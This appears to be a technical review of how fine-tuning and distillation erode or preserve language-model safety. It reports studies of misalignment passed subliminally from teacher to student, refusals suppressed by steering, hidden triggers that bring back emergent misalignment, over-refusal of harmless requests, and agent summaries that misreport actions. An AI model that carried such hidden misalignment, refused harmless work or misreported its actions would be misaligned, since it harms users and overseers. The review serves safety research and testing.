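A small effect can compound when the teacher changes between rounds. Suppose the cue multiplies the odds of a certain opening word by 1.5, and the word's initial probability is 1%. A student that matches a frozen teacher stops at about 1.5%. If the student becomes the teacher after each round, the odds are multiplied again each time, and the probability reaches 57% after 12 rounds. In the experiment, the models did change most in the first few tokens of their answers, where refusals usually begin. Compounding doesn't explain why they drifted towards compliance, since neither cue had made the original models comply more.

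A typical team should expect less misalignment than these results show, because the researchers reported the most misaligned usable version from each run. Randomly chosen harmless prompts didn't cause the effect by themselves, but harmless prompts selected for their likely damage raised compliance to as much as 83% for Qwen and 70% for Phi. The effect grew with model size, from no increase in a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen model to 64 points in a 32-billion-weight one. A team that uses self-distillation should keep the teacher fixed during each run and test refusals before making the student the next teacher.

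### Subliminal learning

A teacher model can pass on a trait to its student through data that seems unrelated to the trait, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues, who told a teacher model that it was obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers sometimes showed the same preference, although the data never mentioned the animal. Misalignment can be passed on in the same way, so filtering the data for harmful content isn't enough to prevent it.

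The usual explanation depends on the teacher and student having the same starting weights. Suppose earlier training moved the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any input, its outputs then differ from the student's by about J·d, where J is a matrix showing how much each output responds to each weight. With a squared-error loss and a learning rate η, one step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by η·Jᵀ·J·d. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is:

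d · (η·Jᵀ·J·d) = η·|J·d|² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, whatever the input. Training the student to continue the teacher's number sequences can therefore also move it towards the teacher's animal preferences. If the two models start with different weights, J differs between them and the guarantee no longer holds.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that shared starting weights are required. Later experiments contradict this but confirm that traits pass much more strongly between closely related models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small student models on numbers from teachers that favoured a particular animal. They counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column shows how far the probability rose in those students.

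| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Tang and colleagues also produced the effect with full fine-tuning, so it isn't only an artifact of LoRA. Much of the signal can lie simply in how often the teacher uses each number. When they replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference.

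### How much caution gets through

A fondness for cats is harmless, but weakened refusals can pass to a student in a similar way. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, suppressed a teacher's refusals by adjusting its internal activity, then had it answer harmless prompts. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers and measured how much of the damage reached it:

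transfer = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (teacher's rate − original teacher's rate)

With the strongest adjustment, a Qwen teacher's harmful-response rate rose from 4% to 92%. Its student's rate was 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the unadjusted teacher. The student's 54-point increase was therefore 61% of the teacher's 88-point increase. Less transferred with Llama 2, whose student stayed at 5% when the teacher was at 45%. Even when the Llama 2 teacher answered nearly every prompt, at most 32% of its increase transferred. With only 100 test prompts, each student's rate could be off by about 10 points.

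Those students were copies of their teachers, but a more realistic experiment found transfer between model families. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harming people in order to reach a business goal, and another to avoid it. Both copies answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers trained students on only the correct answers. They then tested the students on workplace decisions where the profitable choice could hurt someone. An IBM Granite student chose the safer option 52% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 28% after learning from the reckless one. Results with a Mistral teacher were weaker and less consistent.

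Much of the difference came from about 2% of the tokens, where the two teachers would have produced different words. Most of these tokens were ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving them out of the training loss cut Granite's gap from 23 points to 10, but a Qwen student's gap fell only from 28 to 20.

Refusal tests showed no consistent difference between students of the cautious and reckless teachers. A team that checks only refusals could therefore choose a teacher that makes its agent more willing to harm people for a business goal. Later preference training made the students more cautious but didn't eliminate the difference in their willingness to cause harm, which is a reason to test the teacher before distilling from it.

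On-policy distillation doesn't prevent this transfer, even though the student writes all the training text. In Tang and Yen's on-policy test, the Granite student chose the safer option 43% of the time with the cautious teacher and 33% with the reckless one. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment passed to students more strongly through on-policy distillation than through SFT on the teacher's answers. An aligned teacher also restored the alignment of misaligned models.

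### Safety from a suitable teacher

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a student model gaining lasting safety. The teacher was SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had built safety into its pre-training by rewriting unsafe web pages and adding refusals. SafeLM keeps its refusals unusually well under further training but has poor general ability.

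The student was an ordinary model of the same size. In the main version, it learned by on-policy distillation on prompts from SafeLM's safety data. It also trained on general instructions and safety examples to protect its abilities. To see whether the safety would last, the researchers then fine-tuned every model on school maths. Every model also had the same conventional safety training. The table gives average harmful-response rates on four tests and average scores on four general tests.

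| Model | Harmful responses before maths | After maths | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student without distillation | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| On-policy, conventionally trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |
| Off-policy, SafeLM teacher | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| On-policy, SafeLM teacher | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| SafeLM itself | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |

Only the combination of SafeLM and on-policy distillation gave lasting protection. The off-policy student looked just as safe until the maths training, so a test straight after distillation would not have shown the difference. On-policy training probably helped because SafeLM could correct the student's own text as it became harmful.

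The protection was weaker in larger models from another family. After the maths training, a Llama model with 8 billion weights gave harmful responses 11.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% without distillation. The advantage disappeared when at least 20% of the later training examples were harmful. All the language-model safety results come from a single teacher model, because few safety-pretrained models exist.

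A team without such a teacher can use the student's own model as the teacher, with a written safety policy in its prompt. *PolicyAlign* (2026) does this with reverse KL, which pushes the student away from answers to which the policy-guided teacher assigns low probability. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that when every token is scored this way, the teacher's guidance becomes unreliable once the student is well into an unsafe answer, and much of the training goes into copying the teacher's change of style. EOPSA therefore trains more selectively, as does *SafeSteer* (2026).

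### Why similar teachers give different results

The distillation prompts determine which of the teacher's behaviours the student can learn. Budathoki and colleagues used teachers that could refuse, but the Dolly prompts contained nothing they would refuse, so the students learned only to be helpful. A team that wants to preserve refusals should include harmful requests in the distillation data. The choice of prompts may matter less for repairing emergent misalignment, which Askin and colleagues reversed with aligned data from almost any subject or type of task.

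Harmful requests in the training data help only if the student learns the right way to respond to them, and o1-mini's borderline answers seem to have made that unclear. If the teacher's token probabilities are available, on-policy distillation is probably better. If the teacher is hosted and returns only text, short, clear refusals are safer.

The teacher's size and benchmark scores are weak predictors of whether it will make a student safer. A team should test a possible teacher's refusals and its decisions on realistic tasks, then run a small distillation and test the student in the same way. If the team expects to fine-tune the student again, the trial should include a short round of fine-tuning.

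## Preserving alignment during training and what it costs

A team can protect a model's alignment before, during or after fine-tuning, or put a separate filter around the finished model. These protections may lower task scores, require extra compute or cause refusals of harmless requests.

### The alignment tax

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RL from human feedback, used the term "alignment tax" in a 2019 talk and credited it to Eliezer Yudkowsky. He meant everything developers give up by insisting that a system be aligned, including time and money. Studies of language models usually measure only the lost capability. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it for reasoning models as:

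tax = max(0, score before safety training − score after)

Capability loss is the drop in a model's test score, so a fall from 70% to 66% is a loss of 4 points and an improvement counts as no loss. The result depends on the test, since a model can stay as good at maths while getting worse at conversation.

When Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human preferences in 2022, it got worse at some standard tasks, such as translating French into English. Mixing pre-training text into the reinforcement learning stage reversed most of the decline. The same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that alignment training lowered the scores of small models but not those of models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights, which improved on some tests.

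### Safety training for reasoning models

The question came up again with reasoning models because they can write harmful content while reasoning, even if they then refuse. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) gave two of these models safety training. For SFT, they used three published sets of safe reasoning (STAR-1, SafeChain and R2D-R1). For RL, they used STAR-1's prompts and a separate model with 8 billion weights to score the answers. The table shows the share of risky requests refused on one safety test and the average score on four maths and science tests.

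| Training | DeepSeek 7B: refused | DeepSeek 7B: reasoning | Qwen3-8B: refused | Qwen3-8B: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 54.5% | 40% | 67.7% |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 41% | 50.6% | 43% | 59.9% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 25% | 52.7% | 29% | 64.7% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 59% | 54.5% | 51% | 68.1% |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 66% | 55.9% | 58% | 68.5% |

RL produced the safest models and did not lower the average reasoning score. SFT on STAR-1 did not lower the average either, although it reduced the DeepSeek model's science score by 1.7 points. The choice of dataset affected reasoning more than the choice between SFT and RL. Training on R2D-R1 could lower reasoning scores by nearly 8 points and improve safety very little.

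One reason may be how closely the training examples match the model's own outputs. DeepSeek-R1 generated STAR-1's answers, and the DeepSeek model in the table was distilled from R1. On another safety test, STAR-1 raised that model's score by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised an IBM Granite model's by only 0.02. The Granite model also had less room to improve because it started out safer.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this idea by rewriting safety examples in the target model's style before SFT. Compared with the original examples, the rewritten ones gave 30.2% higher average reasoning accuracy for one dataset and 21.2% higher for another, while maintaining safety. This agrees with the earlier evidence that models forget less when they learn from answers close to their own.

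Sun and colleagues change the training step instead. At each step, they calculate one gradient for safety, s, and another for reasoning, r. If the two point in opposing directions, so that s · r is negative, they remove the conflicting part of s:

corrected s = s − (s · r / |r|²) · r

Suppose s is (1, −2) and r is (1, 1). Then s · r is −1 and |r|² is 2, so the corrected gradient is (1.5, −1.5), which no longer opposes r. The researchers report better safety with no loss of reasoning on models with 1.5 to 671 billion weights. The guarantee holds only for small steps and for the kinds of reasoning in the training batch, so the team still needs good reasoning data.

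### Before fine-tuning: FRPO

Ordinary safety training rewards a model for behaving well in its current form. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* introduces fine-tuning robust policy optimisation (FRPO), which also prepares the model for later changes. FRPO tries to raise the reward of the worst-performing model within a fixed KL divergence of the current one.

It doesn't have to build those models, because a formula gives the worst case from the current model's own answers:

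robust reward = −λ · ln( average of e^(−reward/λ) )

A smaller λ gives low rewards more influence. With a very large λ, the formula becomes the ordinary average and FRPO becomes GRPO. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.8, while another earns 0.95 on 90% of its answers and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.855, but with λ at 0.2 its robust reward is 0.45, so FRPO ranks the consistent model higher. The bad answers matter because later fine-tuning could make them common.

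The researchers used either FRPO or GRPO to safety-train Mistral and Qwen models of about 7 billion weights on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, sampling eight answers to each. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or school maths. The FRPO models kept higher refusal rates than the GRPO models. Mistral's maths score after fine-tuning was 56.2% with FRPO, 55.5% with GRPO and 57.4% with neither.

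FRPO can also protect other abilities. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models to score 73% on competition maths and then fine-tuned them on code. The GRPO model's maths score fell to 42.3%, while the best FRPO model's fell to 64.5%. The two models' coding scores were almost identical.

FRPO needs no more compute than GRPO. Under the cost assumptions used earlier, two passes with 1,000-token answers would take about 4 H100 hours, or $11, plus the cost of scoring the answers. But a team that downloads a safety-trained model would otherwise skip this stage. FRPO also requires the model's weights, an RL system and graders for both safety and helpfulness. It therefore makes most sense for a developer releasing a model, or for a team that will tune the same base model many times.

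### During fine-tuning: safety examples

The simplest protection is to add safe answers to the task data. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) trained a LoRA for Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus up to 1,000 safety examples. They found that refusals of harmful requests worked better than other kinds of safe answer. Their selection method keeps only these refusals, labels each by type of harm and draws equally from every type. The table shows how often models responded harmfully to requests disguised to get past refusals.

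| Safety examples added | Share of task data | Chosen at random | Selected refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 58% | about 58% |
| 50 | 0.25% | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 0.75% | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 1.25% | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 2.5% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Selecting safety examples carefully helped most when there were only 100 to 150 of them. With 500, the advantage was under one point, so a team with plenty of safety data has little reason to do it. Helpfulness stayed about the same. Adding 250 examples of typical length raises training compute by about 1%, and the method works with hosted fine-tuning because it changes only the data.

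### Over-refusal

Too much safety data makes a model refuse harmless requests. Pham and colleagues tested this with questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Refusals of these questions rose as they added safety examples, even after the drop in harmful answers had levelled off.

*PolicyAlign* shows how large this effect can be. It compares several ways of giving Qwen2.5-7B the same kind of safety policy. The paper's own method, a form of self-distillation, trains on the requests where the policy changes the model's behaviour most.

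| Method | Harmful responses | Harmless requests answered | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 94.4% | 43.8% |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 44.9% |
| SFT on safe answers | 8.0% | 81.6% | 38.0% |
| GRPO | 7.5% | 82.0% | 43.6% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 44.6% |

GRPO avoided nearly all of SFT's loss in general ability, but the model it produced refused about as many harmless requests as the SFT model. A team that measured only harmful responses and general scores would have missed these refusals. PolicyAlign reduced them, but the resulting model still answered fewer harmless requests than the original model.

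The harmless questions in this test are unusually likely to trigger refusals, so ordinary users would see fewer mistaken refusals. Users of a product about medicine, security or law might see many. The best safeguard is to train on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, paired with helpful answers. Half the prompts in FRPO's training set were of this kind.

### During fine-tuning: a KL penalty

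A KL penalty discourages the model from changing its answers more than the task requires:

total loss = SFT loss + λ · KL divergence from the original model

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared this with several alternatives on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the model on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, then asked it unrelated questions. In separate runs, they trained on harmless tasks to see whether each defence stopped the model from learning. For the one RL task, school maths, they used a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights.

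One defence mixes 5% ordinary chat data into the training set, chosen either at random or by a score that favours examples to which a misaligned model assigns much lower probability than an aligned one does. Another, preventive steering, adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activity during training, so that fitting the data requires less change to the weights in that direction. Inoculation prompting similarly tells the model during training that it is evil, then removes the instruction afterwards. The first two columns of the table show averages across the four flawed datasets.

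| Defence | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers | Redefined arithmetic | Faroese questions | School maths with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 37.7% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| 5% random chat | 2.2% | 18.5% | 38.2% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
| 5% selected chat | 1.0% | 13.4% | 38.5% | 40.3% | Not reported |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 39.2% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
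| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 38.4% | 43.0% | 91.0% |

The KL penalty nearly eliminated misaligned answers, but it also prevented the model from learning arithmetic in which symbols such as + and × had new meanings. It is a poor choice when the original model would almost never give the right answer. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a more realistic example of unfamiliar material. Preventive steering worked well in SFT but ruined the RL run.

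The misalignment rate also depends on the strength of the penalty, λ. In training on bad medical advice, it fell from 15.4% at λ = 0.01 to 10.3% at 0.03 and 1.6% at 0.1. A team has to try several values and check both the task score and safety each time.

These results concern emergent misalignment, not refusals. A KL penalty may not preserve refusals if the training data contains no harmful requests. The selected chat examples wouldn't replace Pham and colleagues' safety data either, because Kaczér and colleagues removed refusals from them after finding that refusals made answers less coherent. A team worried about both emergent misalignment and the loss of refusals needs both kinds of example.

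The penalty requires an extra pass through the original model. With a LoRA, the program can run this pass by switching the adapter off, so it doesn't need to store a second copy of the weights. The pass raises training compute by about half, which would add less than a dollar to a typical small run.

Selecting the chat data takes more work. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 examples takes 0.7 GPU hours, compared with 80 hours for 100 fine-tuning runs. For a company offering fine-tuning to many customers, scoring would add less than 1% to the compute for those 100 runs. For a team doing one run of 0.8 hours, it nearly doubles the compute, and the team also needs some misaligned models for the scoring.

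### After fine-tuning: SafeLoRA

SafeLoRA, which Hsu and colleagues published in 2024, edits a finished adapter without further training. It assumes that the difference between a model's weights before and after its developer's alignment training shows which directions matter for safety. It then works through the adapted layers:

1. Subtract the unaligned weights from the aligned ones to get a matrix V.
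2. Calculate C = V · Vᵀ / |V|, where |V| is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. Multiplying a change by C emphasises the directions that alignment training changed most.
3. Compare the adapter's change, ΔW, with C · ΔW. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, replace ΔW with C · ΔW. Otherwise, leave the layer alone.

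In a simplified case with one alignment direction, suppose an adapter's change has length 3 along that direction and 4 at right angles to it. The similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. If the threshold were 0.7, the similarity would fall below it and SafeLoRA would discard the part at right angles, which might include some of what the model had learned about the task.

The method needs no data and takes only a few matrix multiplications per layer, but it requires the unaligned version of the model, which some developers don't publish. A higher threshold edits more layers, so the team should test task performance and safety together when choosing the threshold.

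### After fine-tuning: SafeSteer

*SafeSteer* uses distillation to strengthen refusals while changing as little else as possible. The teacher is the model itself, with its internal activity altered:

1. Run the model on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions, and use the difference in its activity to find a "refusal direction".
2. Add this direction to the activity at one layer. The resulting teacher refuses everything, including harmless requests.
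3. Have the teacher answer the harmless instructions, and find the 50 tokens that the added direction makes more probable most often. They include words such as "Sorry" and "illegal".
4. Have the unaltered model, as the student, answer 100 harmful prompts eight times each.
5. Train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for those 50 tokens only, using reverse KL.

The table gives average harmful-response rates on seven tests and average scores on five general ones.

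| Model | Harmful: before | Harmful: after | General: before | General: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% | 0.9% | 71.7% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% | 1.5% | 68.9% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3% | 4.1% | 63.6% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 3.5% | 63.6% | 63.2% |

Restricting training to 50 tokens protects the model's other abilities. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 44.9% on maths and coding with this restriction, but 41.1% when trained on every token. One pass over the prompts produces only 800 answers, so the method takes little compute, but the team needs access to the model's weights and activations.

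All four models were already fairly safe, so these results are weak evidence that SafeSteer can repair a badly damaged model. Repair is plausible because fine-tuned models usually still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but a team should test SafeSteer on its own model. The team should also check over-refusal separately, because the teacher refuses everything and none of the 12 tests measures over-refusal directly.

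### Remedies that hide misalignment

Some protections remove emergent misalignment from ordinary tests, but it can reappear when the prompt changes. Dubiński and colleagues found that this happens even when flawed data makes up most of the training mix. GPT-4o fine-tuned on 90% insecure code and 10% good chat data gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 25% when told to answer inside a Python template.

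Further alignment training worked better. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of good chat. Misalignment almost disappeared on ordinary questions and fell to 0.41% with the coding template. This is about ten times the rate without the template, but a small test would probably miss it.

Inoculation prompts can create new triggers for misalignment. Some GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious and evil later gave misaligned answers when told to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI". That instruction had no such effect on the original model. In another experiment, models trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions became misaligned when the researchers used the training prompt again. The misalignment rate was about 22% when another model had written the training answers, and about 12% when the model had written its own.

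Kaczér and colleagues found low rates of misalignment when they mixed in chat data, but their main test had only eight questions, each in three formats, so it could have missed similar triggers. Removing flawed examples is therefore safer than diluting them with other data.

### A separate filter

An external filter scans requests, answers or both, and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It doesn't alter the tuned model, so it can't cause forgetting, and the team can keep the filter when they retrain or change the base model.

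Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters meant mainly to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. In a test of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased serving compute by 23.7% and the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes a newer version that needs much less compute. A light check uses the model's internal activity to screen every exchange, and a larger classifier examines only the suspicious ones. The system adds about 1% to compute and refuses 0.05% of real traffic. Out of a million requests a month, it would wrongly block at most 500, compared with about 3,800 for the earlier version.

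A team with a small model is unlikely to get the same figures, because a filter of a given size adds proportionally more computation to a smaller model. A filter with 1 billion weights uses 2 billion operations to read a token, an eighth of what an 8-billion-weight model uses to process it. An 8-billion-weight filter would double the operations for that model, and would use eight times as many operations as a 1-billion-weight model. GPU time increases by less than the number of operations because a filter can read all the tokens at once. A filter that covers other subjects besides weapons will probably also block more harmless requests.

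Filters also miss harmful outputs that look like normal answers, as insecure code and bad financial advice can. They are therefore better at compensating for lost refusals than for emergent misalignment. They offer no protection if someone copies the weights and runs the model without the filter.

### Benefit and price

For most teams, the best starting point is a few hundred safety examples along with harmless requests that sound dangerous. A KL penalty is worth trying if the training data may contain flaws and the task isn't too far from what the model already does. A product open to the public should usually have a filter as well, because training protections reduce harmful answers but don't eliminate them.

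The percentages below come from different models and tests, so they don't rank the methods.

| Protection | Effect on harmful behaviour | Effect on the task | Added compute and data | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRPO | More refusals survive later fine-tuning than with GRPO | Maths score within about 1 point of the original model's | A full RL stage; 2,000 prompts | Weights, an RL system and graders |
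| 250 selected refusals in 20,000 examples | Harmful responses fell from about 58% to 12% | Helpfulness steady; over-refusal grows with more examples | About 1% more training | Training data only |
| KL penalty | Misaligned answers fell from 18.8% to 1.6%; refusals not tested | Can block learning of very unfamiliar behaviour | About half as much again for LoRA training; no data | Training code and original weights |
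| SafeLoRA | Removes weight changes outside the alignment directions | May remove some task learning | A few matrix multiplications per layer; no data | Adapter, aligned weights and unaligned weights |
| SafeSteer | Harmful responses fell by 0.2 to 3.1 points on models already fairly safe | General scores changed by less than 1 point | A short training run; 100 harmful prompts and 320 to build the teacher | Weights and internal activity |
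| External filter | Successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% with the 2025 version | Model unchanged; the 2026 version refuses 0.05% of traffic | About 1% of serving compute for a large model; more for a small one | Requests and answers; the cheapest version also needs internal activity |

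## Testing a tuned model for capability and safety

A team should run every test on both the tuned model and the model it started from, because only the comparison shows what training changed. Before seeing any results, the team should also decide which ones would stop the release, because a small rise in harmful answers is easy to excuse once the target-task score looks good.

### The test procedure

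Both models should run with the product's output limit, sampling settings and system prompt (the standing instructions that open each conversation).

| Test | What to run | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|
| Target task | Real inputs that the team kept out of training | The score misses the level in the specification, or a prompted model does as well for less |
| Off-task abilities | Instruction following, reasoning and anything else the product relies on | An ability the product needs falls by more than 5 points |
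| Coherence | A random sample of answers from every other test | Clearly more answers fail to make sense or address the request |
| Harmful requests | Published lists, plus requests about the product's own subject | The harmful-response rate rises clearly, or the model gives even one answer that could cause severe harm |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | The 250 safe prompts in a test called XSTest, plus the product's own | Wrong refusals rise by more than the product can tolerate, such as 5 points |
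| Open-ended questions outside the training subject | Several hundred questions, asked plainly and again in the product's format | People confirm more malicious or deceptive answers than the original model gives |
| Tool use, for agents | Tasks on copies of the real tools, some with a tempting shortcut that breaks a rule | The model takes a serious action that nobody authorised |

The numerical limits are starting points rather than standards. Domingues and colleagues use the same 5-point limit to flag models whose apparent misalignment might be due to lost capability. Developers can skip the free-text tests for a classifier that returns only a probability, provided users can't reach the model any other way.

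Open-ended questions need to be asked both in their ordinary form and in a form that resembles the training data, because misalignment may appear only in the second. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained partly on poisonous fish recipes matched the original model on a test of truthfulness, so that test did not reveal its misalignment.

Agents need their own test because a model can refuse harmful questions and still take harmful actions. For a customer-service agent, one task might be a request for a refund above the agent's approval limit. The team should check what the agent changed in the test copy of the database, since the agent's written summary may be wrong.

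### The National Research Council Canada study

Vishnubhotla and colleagues, at the National Research Council Canada, showed how easily such tests can mislead. They trained adapters for four chat models: Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion. The five datasets were all harmless:

- Alpaca's general instructions
- school maths problems
- science questions with written reasoning
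- multiple-choice science questions
- true-or-false questions about a passage

For each model and dataset, they tried adapters of rank 16 and 64, applied either to all the main layers or only to some of the attention matrices. They saved a version after each of five epochs (passes through the data), which gave 400 versions in all. Each version answered 1,840 unsafe questions from four collections. They judged the answers mainly with Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

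Harmful responses generally rose during the first two passes and fell later. After the last pass, only the smallest Llama model was more harmful on average than before training. The two 8-billion-parameter models were about the same as before, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had started with a high rate, had improved. Accuracy was usually highest after the last pass, so teams would tend to choose these later, safer versions. Nobody knows why safety recovered, and the recovery is a poor reason to train for longer, since repeated passes can damage other abilities.

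An earlier study by the same group found no such recovery. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Mistral models on Alpaca and Dolly, and compliance with unsafe requests rose or stayed high through all five passes. They used a learning rate one-tenth of that in the later study, and they measured whether the model complied, not whether its answer was harmful. That difference matters because when Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model on Alpaca in the later study, harmful answers fell between the first and fifth passes while compliance rose.

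The choice of test questions could also reverse the conclusion about whether training had made a model safer. After training on school maths, the larger Llama model gave harmful responses much less often than before on one set of questions, but more often on another.

### One-word answers

The largest apparent safety failures in the Canadian study were partly due to incoherent replies. Models trained to answer with a single letter or word began answering all kinds of prompts that way. One replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying the evidence of a murder. Llama Guard marked many such replies as unsafe, although they gave no help. Among the 8-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on multiple-choice questions, the most accurate had a measured harmful-response rate of 35.8%, up from 6.8% before training.

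Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity alongside safety scores. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, in their case GPT-2:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

If the average loss is 2.3 nats, the perplexity is about 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. A sharp rise in perplexity suggests that the tuned model has stopped writing normal sentences, but an unusual but sensible answer also scores high, so someone should read a sample of its output.

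If a product needs one-letter answers, its safety tests should include multiple-choice questions. For example, a tester could ask which of four substances would work best for poisoning someone, so that a single letter would be a harmful answer. According to research that Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite, multiple-choice wording can get a model to answer questions it would otherwise refuse.

Tests for emergent misalignment have the same weakness. Nadaf explains that a judge may treat nonsense as misaligned because the nonsense doesn't reject harm, so the measured misalignment rate rises as fluency falls. Nadaf therefore counts an answer as misaligned only if it scores at least 50 out of 100 for coherence. But if a model breaks down almost completely, hardly any answers reach that threshold and the rate drops, as if the model had recovered. Evaluations should always report the share of coherent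 answers alongside the misalignment rate.

### SafeLoRA against ordinary LoRA

The Canadian study also tested SafeLoRA, which edits an adapter after training. The table shows accuracy and harmful-response rates for the two 8-billion-weight models. The ordinary LoRA results are for its most accurate version. For SafeLoRA, the researchers reported results for both the most accurate version and the least harmful one.

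| Model and task | LoRA: accuracy | LoRA: harmful | SafeLoRA, most accurate: accuracy | SafeLoRA, most accurate: harmful | SafeLoRA, safest: accuracy | SafeLoRA, safest: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, maths | 68.5% | 6.9% | 67.8% | 3.2% | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| Llama, science reasoning | 74.1% | 3.6% | 69.9% | 6.7% | 67.7% | 3.3% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 85.6% | 6.5% | 85.6% | 5.2% | 82.8% | 1.8% |
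| Llama, true or false | 90.8% | 7.8% | 90.7% | 10.0% | 90.4% | 7.1% |
| Qwen, maths | 76.8% | 7.0% | 81.6% | 5.9% | 71.0% | 5.1% |
| Qwen, science reasoning | 77.7% | 5.7% | 75.9% | 9.7% | 67.8% | 6.6% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 91.0% | 35.8% | 91.8% | 18.6% | 91.5% | 18.3% |
| Qwen, true or false | 91.3% | 7.1% | 90.9% | 8.2% | 90.3% | 6.5% |

SafeLoRA worked well for Llama on maths, where the most accurate version halved the harmful-response rate and lost less than a point of accuracy. The safest version reduced the harmful-response rate by a further 0.7 points but lowered accuracy by a further 18 points. On science reasoning, SafeLoRA's most accurate versions were less accurate and more harmful than ordinary LoRA. Among the smaller models, SafeLoRA reduced the 1-billion-weight Llama's accuracy on all four tasks, but improved both accuracy and safety for the 4-billion-weight Qwen on maths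 and science reasoning.

The fairest comparison is between the two most accurate versions. The "safest" columns bias the safety comparison toward SafeLoRA, because the study doesn't report the least harmful ordinary LoRA. With 1,840 questions and rates near 5%, differences smaller than about 1.5 points could be due to chance. SafeLoRA is worth trying because it takes little compute, but it may not help.

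### When the judge is wrong

Few teams can read thousands of answers, so most use a language model as a judge. The judge's errors can be as large as the change the team is looking for. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The team should therefore use the same judge, version, instructions and cut-off for both models.

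To measure a judge's errors, people label a sample of answers without seeing its verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of safe answers that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard formula to correct the raw score:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

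For example, *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, in a check of 320 outputs, a Claude judge had a sensitivity of 0.851 and a specificity of 0.989. If that judge flags 4% of a model's answers, the corrected rate is 0.029 / 0.840, or about 3.5%. If it flags 1.1%, the corrected rate is zero, because the judge would wrongly flag 1.1% of a perfectly safe model's answers.

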